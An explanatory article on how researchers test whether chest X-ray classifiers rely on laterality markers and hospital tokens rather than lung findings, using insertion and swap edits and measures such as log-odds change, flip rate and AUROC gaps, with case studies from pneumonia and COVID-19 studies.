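# Testing chest X-ray classifiers by inserting or swapping markers and hospital tokens

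## What are markers and hospital tokens, and why might a classifier rely on them?

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and estimates how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Developers train it on thousands of radiographs already labeled, for instance, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", adjusting the program until its answers mostly agree with the labels. This training does not restrict the program to using the lungs. Radiographs also contain letters, metal tokens and printed words, which staff add for clinical reasons. If these are correlated with the disease in the training images, the program can use them to predict the label, and it may then make errors at a hospital where that correlation doesn't hold.

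Researchers can test whether a classifier relies on a marker by changing the marker and leaving the rest of the image alone. In an insertion test, they paste a marker onto an image that lacks it and compare the predictions before and after. In a swap test, they exchange the markers of two images from different sources and make the same comparison for each.

### What a frontal chest radiograph contains

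For a frontal radiograph, the X-ray beam passes through the chest, from back to front or front to back, onto a detector. Air lets most of the beam through and appears dark, while bone and soft tissue stop more of it and appear light. The two lung fields are therefore large dark areas crossed by the ribs, with the pale shadow of the heart between them and the diaphragm below. Pneumonia typically appears as a pale patch in a lung field, where fluid has replaced air. Most markers are outside the chest, in the borders of the image, which also show the shoulders, the neck and some empty background.

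A marker is any non-anatomical sign on the radiograph. The most familiar is the laterality marker, an L or R for the patient's left or right side. The L appears on the right side of the image because the viewer sees the patient as if face to face (Osmosis, *Chest X-ray interpretation*). Radiographers can place a lead letter in the beam before the exposure or add a digital letter afterwards. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Barry, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) calls the lead letter method the gold standard.

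Whether a radiograph has a lead or a digital letter can be a clue to where it was taken. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Chung, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) examined 421 radiographs of all body parts at a children's hospital in Australia. About a fifth had only a lead marker and about three quarters had only a digital one. A correct lead marker appeared on 23.5 per cent of the images taken inside the imaging department, but on none of the 56 taken elsewhere with a portable machine. The audit was small and the patients were children, but chest radiographs of adults could easily have the same pattern.

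Portable machines are used for patients who cannot stand for the standard frontal view, called posteroanterior (PA), in which the beam enters through the back. These patients usually get an anteroposterior (AP) view instead, often in bed, with the beam entering through the front. The X-ray source is then often only 40 inches from the plate instead of the ideal 72, according to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives two reasons why the heart looks larger on AP films: the source is closer, and the heart, which lies towards the front of the chest, is farther from the detector. Staff may print the view on the image, with words such as "AP", "SUPINE" or "PORTABLE".

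Those words are associated with disease. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high on AP images as on PA images. Yayan attributes this partly to sicker patients and partly to the effects of the view itself, and does not claim that the view causes the finding. Whatever the reason, a classifier in training can use the letters "AP" to predict the label.

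A hospital token is a marker whose style or wording is typical of one hospital or department. A metal letter of a particular shape in a particular corner is a hospital token even if it doesn't name the hospital, as long as other hospitals mark their X-rays differently. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) use the term and show several examples in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*.

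### What a classifier outputs

Most classifiers of this kind are convolutional neural networks, programs that pass an image through many layers of learned filters. The last layer gives a score s, which can be any positive or negative number. A sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. A network for several diseases gives a separate score and probability for each.

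To get a yes or no answer, the user sets a threshold and counts every probability above it as positive. With a lower threshold, the classifier correctly flags more patients with the disease (higher sensitivity) but also wrongly flags more patients without it (lower specificity).

The usual summary of performance over all thresholds is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their values, and can vary with the images in the test set.

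### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the word for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it sorted new pictures with the same layout very well but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved.

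Developers normally hold back a random part of their data as a test set. This set has the same regularities as the training images, so a network that relies on position scores as well on it as one that relies on shape. Only data that differ systematically from the training images can distinguish the two networks. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) adds that the link between shortcut and label may disappear or reverse once the network is in use, and that a reversal makes the network perform worse than it would with no information.

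Markers are good candidates for shortcuts because networks can read them easily. A lead letter has a fixed shape and high contrast, unlike early pneumonia. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, trained a network on 9,437 radiographs of limbs and shoulders to tell left from right, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999, apparently by finding the lead letter. It also correctly classified two images whose markers human reviewers had thought too incomplete to read.

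### How a hospital came to predict pneumonia

Later papers keep citing a case from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

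Part of that gap comes from the patients, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of people too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Another part probably comes from the labels, because the software that processed the Mount Sinai reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites used. Both differences can help a network that recognises Mount Sinai images predict the labels.

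A classifier could score well on some test sets just by identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues ranked the images in a joint Mount Sinai and NIH test set by hospital alone and got an AUROC of 0.861. Based on the pneumonia prevalences, roughly 92 per cent of the pneumonia images in that set came from Mount Sinai and roughly 80 per cent of the others came from NIH. Because the ranking has only two levels, its AUROC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86.

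Zech and colleagues then trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the joint test set and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not used in training. The same network had an AUROC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. This suggests that combining the two hospitals raised the joint score, rather than that the network did worse at a new hospital. AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three quarters of the pairs in the joint test set, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues give much the same explanation, though only as the likely one.

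The inflation matters in practice. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, the network correctly identified 70.6 per cent of the pneumonia-free images in the joint set, but 23.0 per cent of those from Indiana.

The researchers built five artificial cohorts to test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall prevalence of 5 per cent, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each cohort.

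| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the two training hospitals, the networks did equally well there and in Indiana. The more the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals differed, the better the networks did on images from those hospitals, regardless of which had the higher rate. This is strong evidence that the networks used hospital identity. The experiment does not firmly establish that imbalance made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the best and worst results overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). However, the gap between results at the training hospitals and in Indiana was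 statistically significant in all four unbalanced cohorts.

The same thing can happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on the test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8). The two units used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were archived with black and white inverted, and they carried distinctive text indicating laterality and the use of a portable scanner. The researchers noticed these differences only when they inspected the images by eye.

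Testing at an outside hospital will not expose every shortcut of this sort. Portable scans may well be more common among sicker patients in most hospitals, so a network that learned to recognize them could still perform well at a new one. Zech and colleagues raise a similar worry about chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube will often get the diagnosis right but will be of little use for patients who haven't been treated yet.

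### From a heatmap to a test

To find which parts of an image reveal its hospital, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. They divided the images into a 7 by 7 grid and made a heatmap of how strongly each cell indicated a hospital. The corners contributed strongly. On individual images, the heatmap was strongest over a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the field of view, although most other regions also revealed the hospital.

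The heatmaps in the 2018 study came from the network that identified hospitals, and nobody in the study altered a token and reran the pneumonia network. There is good evidence that the pneumonia network used hospital identity, but the idea that it got this from the token is a plausible guess. Later papers tend to overstate the finding. Geirhos and colleagues give the metal token as an example of how the pneumonia network recognised hospitals, and *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* describes a pneumonia model that relied on watermarks.

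Heatmaps of the pneumonia network would have helped, but they would not have shown how much the token affected its output. A heatmap shows where in the image the evidence for an output seems to lie, and Zech and colleagues call the methods for calculating it "inexact". Even if the corner containing the token is bright, a different token there might lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 or hardly change it. To measure the effect, someone has to change the token. *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for COVID-19 Detection Using Chest X-Rays* (2020) reports a test of this kind. The researchers first drew heatmaps, then copied the letters "L PA" from a healthy patient's image onto a COVID-19 image to see whether they could fool the networks.

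Such a test is useful because the lungs stay the same, so a change in the prediction must come from the edit. How much a developer can conclude from it depends on two questions. Suppose that pasting in a token changes the prediction, and the developer then retrains the network to ignore tokens. The first question is whether an unchanged prediction on a second test confirms that the correction worked. The second is what kinds of reliance the test will miss if a network can recognise a hospital from parts of the image that contain no marker.

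## How is an insertion or swap test carried out and measured?

An early example of the method used everyday photographs instead of X-rays. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, a Fisher vector model. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, which nobody had noticed when the collection became a benchmark. The two classifiers identified horses about equally well, with average precision (a summary of ranking quality) of 82 and 80 per cent.

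A heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector model was using the tag. To check, the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, and the model no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. Erasing the tag barely affected the neural network, although the two classifiers had scored almost equally on the standard test. Editing a single picture can show that a tag is able to determine the classification, but a tester needs many images and a measure to find out how often it does.

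*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a set of similar tests for language models. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer. For example, changing the place names in tweets sent to airlines should not affect whether a tweet reads as praise or complaint. Google's commercial model failed 20.8 per cent of these tests. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should push the answer one way, or at least not the other. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, and the test counted as a failure if the score rose by more than 0.1. Neither test needs correct labels or access to the model's internals, because the tester only compares two outputs.

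DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, cite CheckList as the inspiration for swapping markers between chest X-rays. Pasting in a marker is an invariance test. DeGrave and colleagues also predicted that, if the classifier uses the markers, moving one from a COVID-19 image to a healthy image should raise the predicted odds of COVID-19. A change in the predicted direction would therefore indicate a flaw, whereas in Ribeiro and colleagues' directional tests it is what a good model would produce.

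### Preparing the images

The tester first chooses a marker that could predict the label in the training data, usually a hospital token. Heatmaps and visual inspection of the images can both suggest candidates. It's best to write down the expected direction of the effect before running the test, because either direction is easy to explain afterwards.

The tester then cuts a copy of the marker from another image, the donor, or draws a new one. A cut-out has the shape, blur and brightness of a real marker, but a rectangular one also includes some of the donor's background, which may itself be a site cue. Cutting along the outline of the letter avoids most of this problem. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to partly automate the process, in which a heatmap locates the unwanted object and the tester copies that region onto clean images.

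A drawn marker is easier to control. *Attri-Net* (2024) added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to chest radiographs, and *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added an "MGH" tag to hand radiographs. Both studies also added the text to training images of one class, so their models could learn it. For a classifier trained by someone else, a drawn marker is informative only if it resembles the markers in the training images. A made-up tag might have no effect on a classifier that relies heavily on real hospital tokens.

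Larger objects are harder to paste convincingly. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image-generating model to add or remove a suspected shortcut, and gives pacemakers and chest drains as examples of possible shortcuts. However, a generator may also alter some of the anatomy.

The images that receive the marker should come from patients who are not in the classifier's training data, including some with the disease and some without it. The donor and recipient images should also have the same view if possible. The training data may not contain any PA images with an "AP" label, so the classifier's response to one could be hard to interpret.

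The tester then pastes the marker where the donor hospital would put it, at its usual size and brightness. Position matters because a classifier may respond to a token only in its usual corner, and a marker that covers part of the lung could hide signs of disease. Softening the edges of the pasted area avoids a sharp border that no real radiograph has. Even careful editing leaves some traces, so the tester should compare the result with that of a negative control, an edit of the same size that carries no information about the source.

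Finally, the tester runs the classifier on both versions of each image, without retraining it and with any random steps, such as random cropping, switched off. Patients differ in age, build and illness, and these differences can affect the output much more than a marker does. Comparing each image with its own edited version cancels them out, because they are the same before and after the edit.

### Resizing can shrink a letter to a few pixels

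Many classifiers accept only small images, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software shrinks each radiograph to fit. *Classification of racehorse limb radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* used this size and describes its images as "heavily downsampled". In an invented example, a radiograph measures 3,000 by 3,000 pixels and has a side letter 100 pixels high. Shrinking the image to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies every length by 224/3,000, so the letter becomes 7 or 8 pixels high. A printed word with letters 30 pixels high would shrink to about 2 pixels and probably be unreadable, although a faint grey smudge may remain. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the size Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used for photographs of the retina in *Look at What Matters*, the side letter would be 34 pixels high and the word 10.

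The tester should edit the full-size radiograph and then let the classifier's own software shrink it, because a letter pasted onto the small image would have crisper edges than any letter in the training data. The tester should also check that the marker is still visible in the final small image. Some software trims the edges, where most markers are. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, for example, kept only the central part of each test image. If trimming or shrinking has destroyed the marker, an unchanged prediction does not show whether the classifier would use it at a higher resolution.

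### Four types of edit

| Edit | What the tester does | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds a marker to an image that lacks it | Whether adding the marker is enough to change the prediction |
| Removal | Erases a marker from an image that has it | Whether the prediction depends on the marker already there |
| Replacement | Puts a marker of another style in place of the existing one | Whether the style matters, given that some marker is present |
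| Two-way swap | Exchanges the markers of two images from different sources | Whether both predictions move towards the source of the new marker |

Insertion and removal can produce different results on the same classifier. If a classifier recognises a hospital by both its token and the black border around its images, erasing the token may not change the output because the border is still there, while pasting the token onto another hospital's image may change it a lot. If a tester has only tried removal and found no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the token.

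Removing a marker cleanly is also difficult. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* set out to train a network to distinguish left knees from right ones without using the side letters. It avoided covering the letters with black rectangles because right and left markers appear on opposite sides of the image, so the position of the rectangle would have revealed the answer. Erasing the letters without a trace was also hard, since some were very close to the knee or overlapped it. The training images were instead cropped until no letter was visible. Cropping works for training, but in a removal test it would change the framing of the whole image as well as removing the marker. Filling the marker's area with matching background is usually better.

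Replacement suits chest X-rays because most already have a side letter. Swapping one hospital's L for another's leaves one L on the image and changes only its style. Pasting on a second L would create an image that radiographers rarely produce, and the classifier might react to that oddity.

A two-way swap replaces the marker in each of two images with the marker from the other. If the classifier uses the markers, its scores should move in opposite directions on the two images. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from an edit that only disturbs the classifier. But because each image loses one marker and gains another, the tester can't tell whether the loss or the gain changed the score. Separate insertion and removal tests on the same images can help distinguish them.

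### Measuring the change in log odds

Let p be the predicted probability of disease before the edit and q the probability after it. The marker effect for that image is the change in log odds:

d = ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

For a classifier with a sigmoid output, d is just the difference between the two scores before the sigmoid. An effect of +2 multiplies the odds of disease by e², or about 7.4, whatever the starting probability. The change in probability, on the other hand, depends greatly on the starting point:

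| Probability before | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.60 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 6.60 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

The marker shifts the score by the same amount in each row, but it changes the probability more than forty times as much in the middle row as in the bottom one. A tester who used only patients with obvious disease and looked only at probabilities could easily decide that the marker was harmless. The same mistake is possible when comparing classifiers. If retraining makes a classifier more confident, its probabilities will move less when the marker changes, even if it relies on the marker as much as before.

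Log odds can make a clinically trivial change look large. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0007 is also an effect of about +2, but no doctor would care about it. If the software rounds a probability to 1.00, the log odds are infinite, so the tester needs the original score or more decimal places.

With n images, the usual summary is the mean effect, together with the standard deviation to show how much the effect varies:

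mean = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

standard deviation = √[((d₁ − mean)² + … + (dₙ − mean)²)/(n − 1)]

A marker can change individual predictions even when the mean change is near zero. For example, if a token raises the log odds by 2 in 50 portable images and lowers them by 2 in 50 non-portable images, the mean change is 0 but the standard deviation is about 2. This can happen because a neural network can combine features, so the same token may count for the disease in one kind of image and against it in another.

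If the classifier uses the markers, a two-way swap should lower the log odds for images that lose the disease-linked marker and raise them for images that receive it. Averaging all the images together would cancel much of the effect, so a tester should report the two directions separately.

Another option is to average the absolute values of the effects, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out. But any edit that changes the output at all, even a meaningless one, gives an average above zero, so this average is only useful when compared with the same average for a negative control.

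### Counting changed decisions

The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes:

flip rate = (images whose predicted class changes)/n

The flip rate is easy to explain and closer to what matters for patients, since a flipped prediction could lead to a different decision. But it depends on the threshold and on how many images have probabilities near it. With a threshold of 0.5, an effect of +2 in log-odds flips only images whose starting probability was between about 0.12 and 0.50. A test set full of clear-cut cases would have a low flip rate even with a strong marker effect. Counting flips to "disease" and flips to "no disease" separately is also useful, because false alarms and missed diagnoses have different consequences.

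*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports a measure of this kind, called the change rate. The researchers used a generative model to change the view of each radiograph, rather than a marker, and tested classifiers for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). When the training data had the strongest link between view and disease, the change rate was 0.593. It fell to 0.115 when they added altered images to the training data.

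Adebayo and colleagues define a one-directional version, the spurious score. The tester chooses the class that the marker is linked to, here called j, and considers only images that the classifier does not already put in that class:

spurious score = P(predicted class with the marker is j, given that the predicted class without it is not j)

Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for any of the signals they tested, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all signals and classes. These cut-offs are conventions for sorting models in an experiment, and they work well for clear cases. But a hospital would have reason to worry about a score of 0.09 if it meant that one in eleven healthy patients got a wrong diagnosis because of a letter on the X-ray.

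The spurious score and the flip rate can differ widely. Suppose a classifier already puts 800 of 1,000 images in the linked class, and adding the marker moves 180 of the remaining 200 into it. If no image moves out, the flip rate is 180/1,000, or 0.18, while the spurious score is 180/200, or 0.90. The flip rate is low only because most of the images were already in the linked class.

### Comparing performance on aligned and conflicting images

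If the true labels are available, the tester can also measure how much the marker changes the classifier's performance. This requires two versions of the test set. In the aligned version, the disease-linked marker is on the images that show the disease. In the conflicting version, it is on the images that do not. The measure is the difference:

gap = AUROC on the aligned set − AUROC on the conflicting set

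*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* gives a clear example with five chest conditions. A network trained on images with label-linked symbols, then trained further on a small set of images without them, had an average AUROC of 0.992 on the aligned sets and 0.012 on the conflicting ones, a gap of 0.98. An AUROC of 0.012 means that the network ranked nearly every healthy image with the symbol above nearly every diseased image without it. A network with no symbols in its training data scored 0.869 and 0.866. On images without symbols, the two networks scored 0.814 and 0.867, so an ordinary test would have given little idea of how badly the first could fail.

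An invented example shows how the gap relates to the marker effect. Suppose the scores of images with and without the disease follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 log odds, and the mean is 2 log odds higher for images with the disease. The AUROC is then 0.83. Suppose also that the marker adds 2 log odds to the score of any image. In the aligned set, this increases the difference between the means to 4 log odds and raises the AUROC to 0.97. In the conflicting set, it makes the means equal and lowers the AUROC to 0.50, so the gap is 0.47.

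A tester would see none of this by pasting the marker onto every image and recalculating the AUROC, which would still be 0.83 because every score would rise by 2 and the order would stay the same. Accuracy can change because it depends on a fixed threshold. Pahde and colleagues compare accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy after inserting the unwanted feature into images of all classes, and expect a classifier that relies on the feature to do worse on the second set. But accuracy can hide part of the effect. If a marker pushes 50 healthy images and 50 diseased images over the threshold, the 50 new errors and 50 new correct answers cancel out.

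The gap measures harm to diagnosis directly, but it depends on both the marker and how well the classifier reads the lungs. In the example, if the means were 6 apart instead of 2, the same marker effect of 2 would produce a gap of only about 0.03. The marker effect and flip rate don't have this problem and need no labels, so a tester can use them on a hospital's unlabelled images.

### How many independent results are there?

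The results of a test on 1,000 images may not all be independent, because several images can come from the same patient. The NIH collection that DeGrave and colleagues used has 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients, an average of three to four each. Images of one patient share a body shape and often a disease, machine and ward, so a marker is likely to have similar effects on them.

Treating images from the same patient as independent makes the results seem more precise than they are. A hypothetical test might use 400 images, four from each of 100 patients, with a correlation of 0.5 between effects for the same patient. The variance of the mean is then 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be with 400 unrelated images. The test is about as informative as one with 160 patients and one image each, and the true margin of error is about 1.6 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

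The solution is to resample patients rather than images. In a bootstrap, a computer draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It includes all of each chosen patient's images, recalculates the measure, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form an approximate confidence interval. If that interval includes zero, the marker may still have an effect. Showing that an effect is too small to matter requires an equivalence test, with the limit for "too small" chosen in advance.

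If the tester pastes one L from one radiograph onto 500 images, the result may depend on some quirk of that L, and adding more recipients will not reveal this. Using markers from many donors, and resampling the donors as well as the recipients, better shows how the classifier responds to the donor hospital's markers in general. The same problem arises in a swap test when one image appears in several pairs.

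Training adds another source of variation. Networks usually start from partly random settings and see their training images in random order, so networks trained on the same data can rely on a marker to different degrees. Suppose a developer trains five networks by the same method and gets mean marker effects of 0.1, 1.9, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.9 (again, invented numbers). Each value could be very precise if the test set is large. But the average over the runs is 1.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 2.24, so the developer can say very little about how much networks trained this way rely on the marker in general. More training runs would help narrow this interval, but more test images would hardly change it.

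What to resample depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know about one finished classifier can treat it as fixed and resample only patients and donors. A researcher who claims that a training method reduces reliance on markers needs several runs of each method, and should resample both runs and patients. Training takes a long time, so researchers often do only a few runs. DeGrave and colleagues needed about five hours to train each network. Zhang and colleagues ran their main comparisons three times with different random settings, but ran some additional experiments only once. An interval computed from so few runs is rough, so readers learn more if researchers also report the result of each run.

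## What did swapping markers show about COVID-19 classifiers?

When DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between chest X-rays, one prediction moved by almost 14 log odds. But the preprint shows this test on only two pairs of images, and in the second pair the markers made almost no difference. Much of the evidence that the COVID-19 classifiers used shortcuts comes from the experiments that preceded the swap. The numbers below are from the October 2020 preprint of the paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021.

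### Two datasets in which the source predicted the diagnosis

Public COVID-19 X-rays were scarce in 2020, so developers often took them from one small collection and took X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from a large existing archive. DeGrave and colleagues built their Dataset I the same way. Its negative images were the 112,120 NIH radiographs, and its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 radiographs from journal figures and websites.

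For Dataset II, the researchers wanted more similar sources. They took 96,270 negative images from PadChest, the archive of one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive images from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which covers several hospitals in the same region. But the collections date from different periods, so the equipment and working habits may have changed in between.

In both datasets, a network could score almost perfectly by recognising each image's source. GitHub-COVID supplied all 312 positive images in Dataset I and only 96 of the negative ones, so ranking the whole dataset by source alone would give an AUROC above 0.999. In Dataset II it would give exactly 1. In an interview with the Allen School, the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, Janizek called this situation "worst-case confounding" and said that techniques for weakening the link between source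 and label do not work when the link is perfect. A network that had to ignore every difference between the sources would also have to ignore the signs of disease, because the two always occur together in its training data.

Developers usually published instructions for building a classifier rather than the trained classifier itself, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The team therefore built its own networks in the same way, eventually making hundreds. Its results are about a common method of building classifiers, not any particular product.

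The main network was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network that some published COVID-19 classifiers also used. The researchers started with a version already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained it further to recognise COVID-19 and 14 other chest findings. They trained five copies on each dataset, with a different random division of the images each time.

### How the networks did on the other dataset

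Networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset, but only 0.76 on images from Dataset II. For networks trained on Dataset II, the average was 0.995 on new images from the same dataset and 0.70 on images from Dataset I. Choosing two sources from the same region had not prevented the drop in performance on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the predictive performance, which makes sense if performance means the AUROC above the 0.5 expected from guessing. By that measure, the networks trained on Dataset I fell from 0.492 to 0.26, a loss of 47 per cent, and those trained on Dataset II lost about 60 per cent.

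A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts, and the researchers checked two. First, such a large network might be especially prone to learning accidental patterns, but two simpler types of classifier also did much worse on the other dataset. Second, "COVID-19" might mean different things in the two datasets. Images in journal figures probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. So the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained with these labels had an AUROC of 0.973 on their own dataset and 0.74 on the other, so most of the gap remained.

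Shortcuts are the best remaining explanation. But the drop alone does not reveal which shortcuts the networks used, or whether markers were among them.

### How heatmaps and generated images pointed to markers

To look for specific shortcuts, the researchers made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a method that gradually turns each of a set of reference images into the X-ray and adds up how strongly the classifier's output responds to each pixel along the way. To check the heatmaps, they replaced the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest importance in 100 radiographs. This changed the output more than replacing the same number of pixels at random.

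The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, which suggests that the networks had learned something about the disease. The heatmaps also often highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources, and arrows and other annotations found only in GitHub-COVID. Other areas they often highlighted were the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

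The researchers also trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image-generating networks. One learns to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and the other does the reverse. An image converted and then converted back has to be close to the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The CycleGAN made the lungs paler or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

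When the researchers gave the converted images to the COVID-19 classifiers, the AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other. The classifiers mostly scored the images according to the class they had been converted to, so the CycleGAN must have changed the features that most affected their predictions. But it changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so this result doesn't show how much the markers contributed. To measure that, the researchers needed to change the markers alone.

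### The swap and the shoulder test

DeGrave and colleagues took a positive and a negative image whose markers were bright on the heatmaps and swapped the markers, expecting the two scores to move towards each other. As a negative control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the supplement, they repeated the test on a second pair, whose markers were not bright on the heatmaps.

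The researchers tested the patient's position in a similar way. The shoulders tended to be at the upper border in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. The researchers moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative image to its top corners and compared the effect with that of 1,000 random patches. They repeated this on another image.

| Edit | Change in log odds | p-value | Random edits with a greater effect, out of 1,000 |
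|---|---|---|---|
| Marker swap, first pair, positive image | −5.63 | 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| Marker swap, first pair, negative image | +13.85 | 5.00 × 10⁻³ | 4 |
| Marker swap, second pair, positive image | less than 0.1 in size | 0.900 | 900 |
| Marker swap, second pair, negative image | less than 0.1 in size | 0.251 | 250 |
| Shoulders moved, first image | +6.57 | 5.00 × 10⁻³ | 4 |
| Shoulders moved, second image | +5.42 | 7 × 10⁻³ | 6 |

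The last column follows from the p-values. (For the first shoulder edit, the outputs printed in the figure differ by 6.47, while the caption gives 6.57. Nothing depends on the difference.)

### What the p-values mean

The p-values here are empirical, meaning that they come from counting actual edits instead of from a theoretical curve. If n is the number of random edits and r is the number of those that moved the output further than the real edit did, then

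p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real edit as one of the possible edits, so p can never be zero. For the positive image in the first pair, no random patch lowered the output as much as the marker did. This gives p = 1/1,001, or 9.99 × 10⁻⁴, the smallest value that 1,000 random edits can produce. For the negative image, p is 5.00 × 10⁻³, or 5/1,001, so r must be 4.

Four random patches therefore raised the output by more than 13.85 log odds. They may have included part of the marker, but some other feature of the positive image could also have caused the increase.

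These p-values compare one edit with other edits to the same image. They are good evidence that the marker swap had an unusually large effect for an edit of its size, although random patches are a weak control because few of them contain anything as sharp as a letter. They provide no evidence about other patients, because the p-value for the first pair would be just as small if markers had no effect on any other X-ray in the dataset. Using 10,000 random patches instead of 1,000 would not change that.

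### How large were the effects?

An increase of 13.85 in log odds multiplies the odds by e^13.85, or about one million. A decrease of 5.63 divides them by about 279. The shoulder edits multiplied the odds by about 710 and 230.

Both images started with extreme scores, so even these large factors would not have moved either image across a threshold of 0.5. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to just under 0.50. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, or from a probability of 0.99995 to 0.99. A tester who looked only at the flip rate at that threshold would have found no effect. However, a user might well choose a lower threshold, since fewer than 1 in 300 images in Dataset I were positive.

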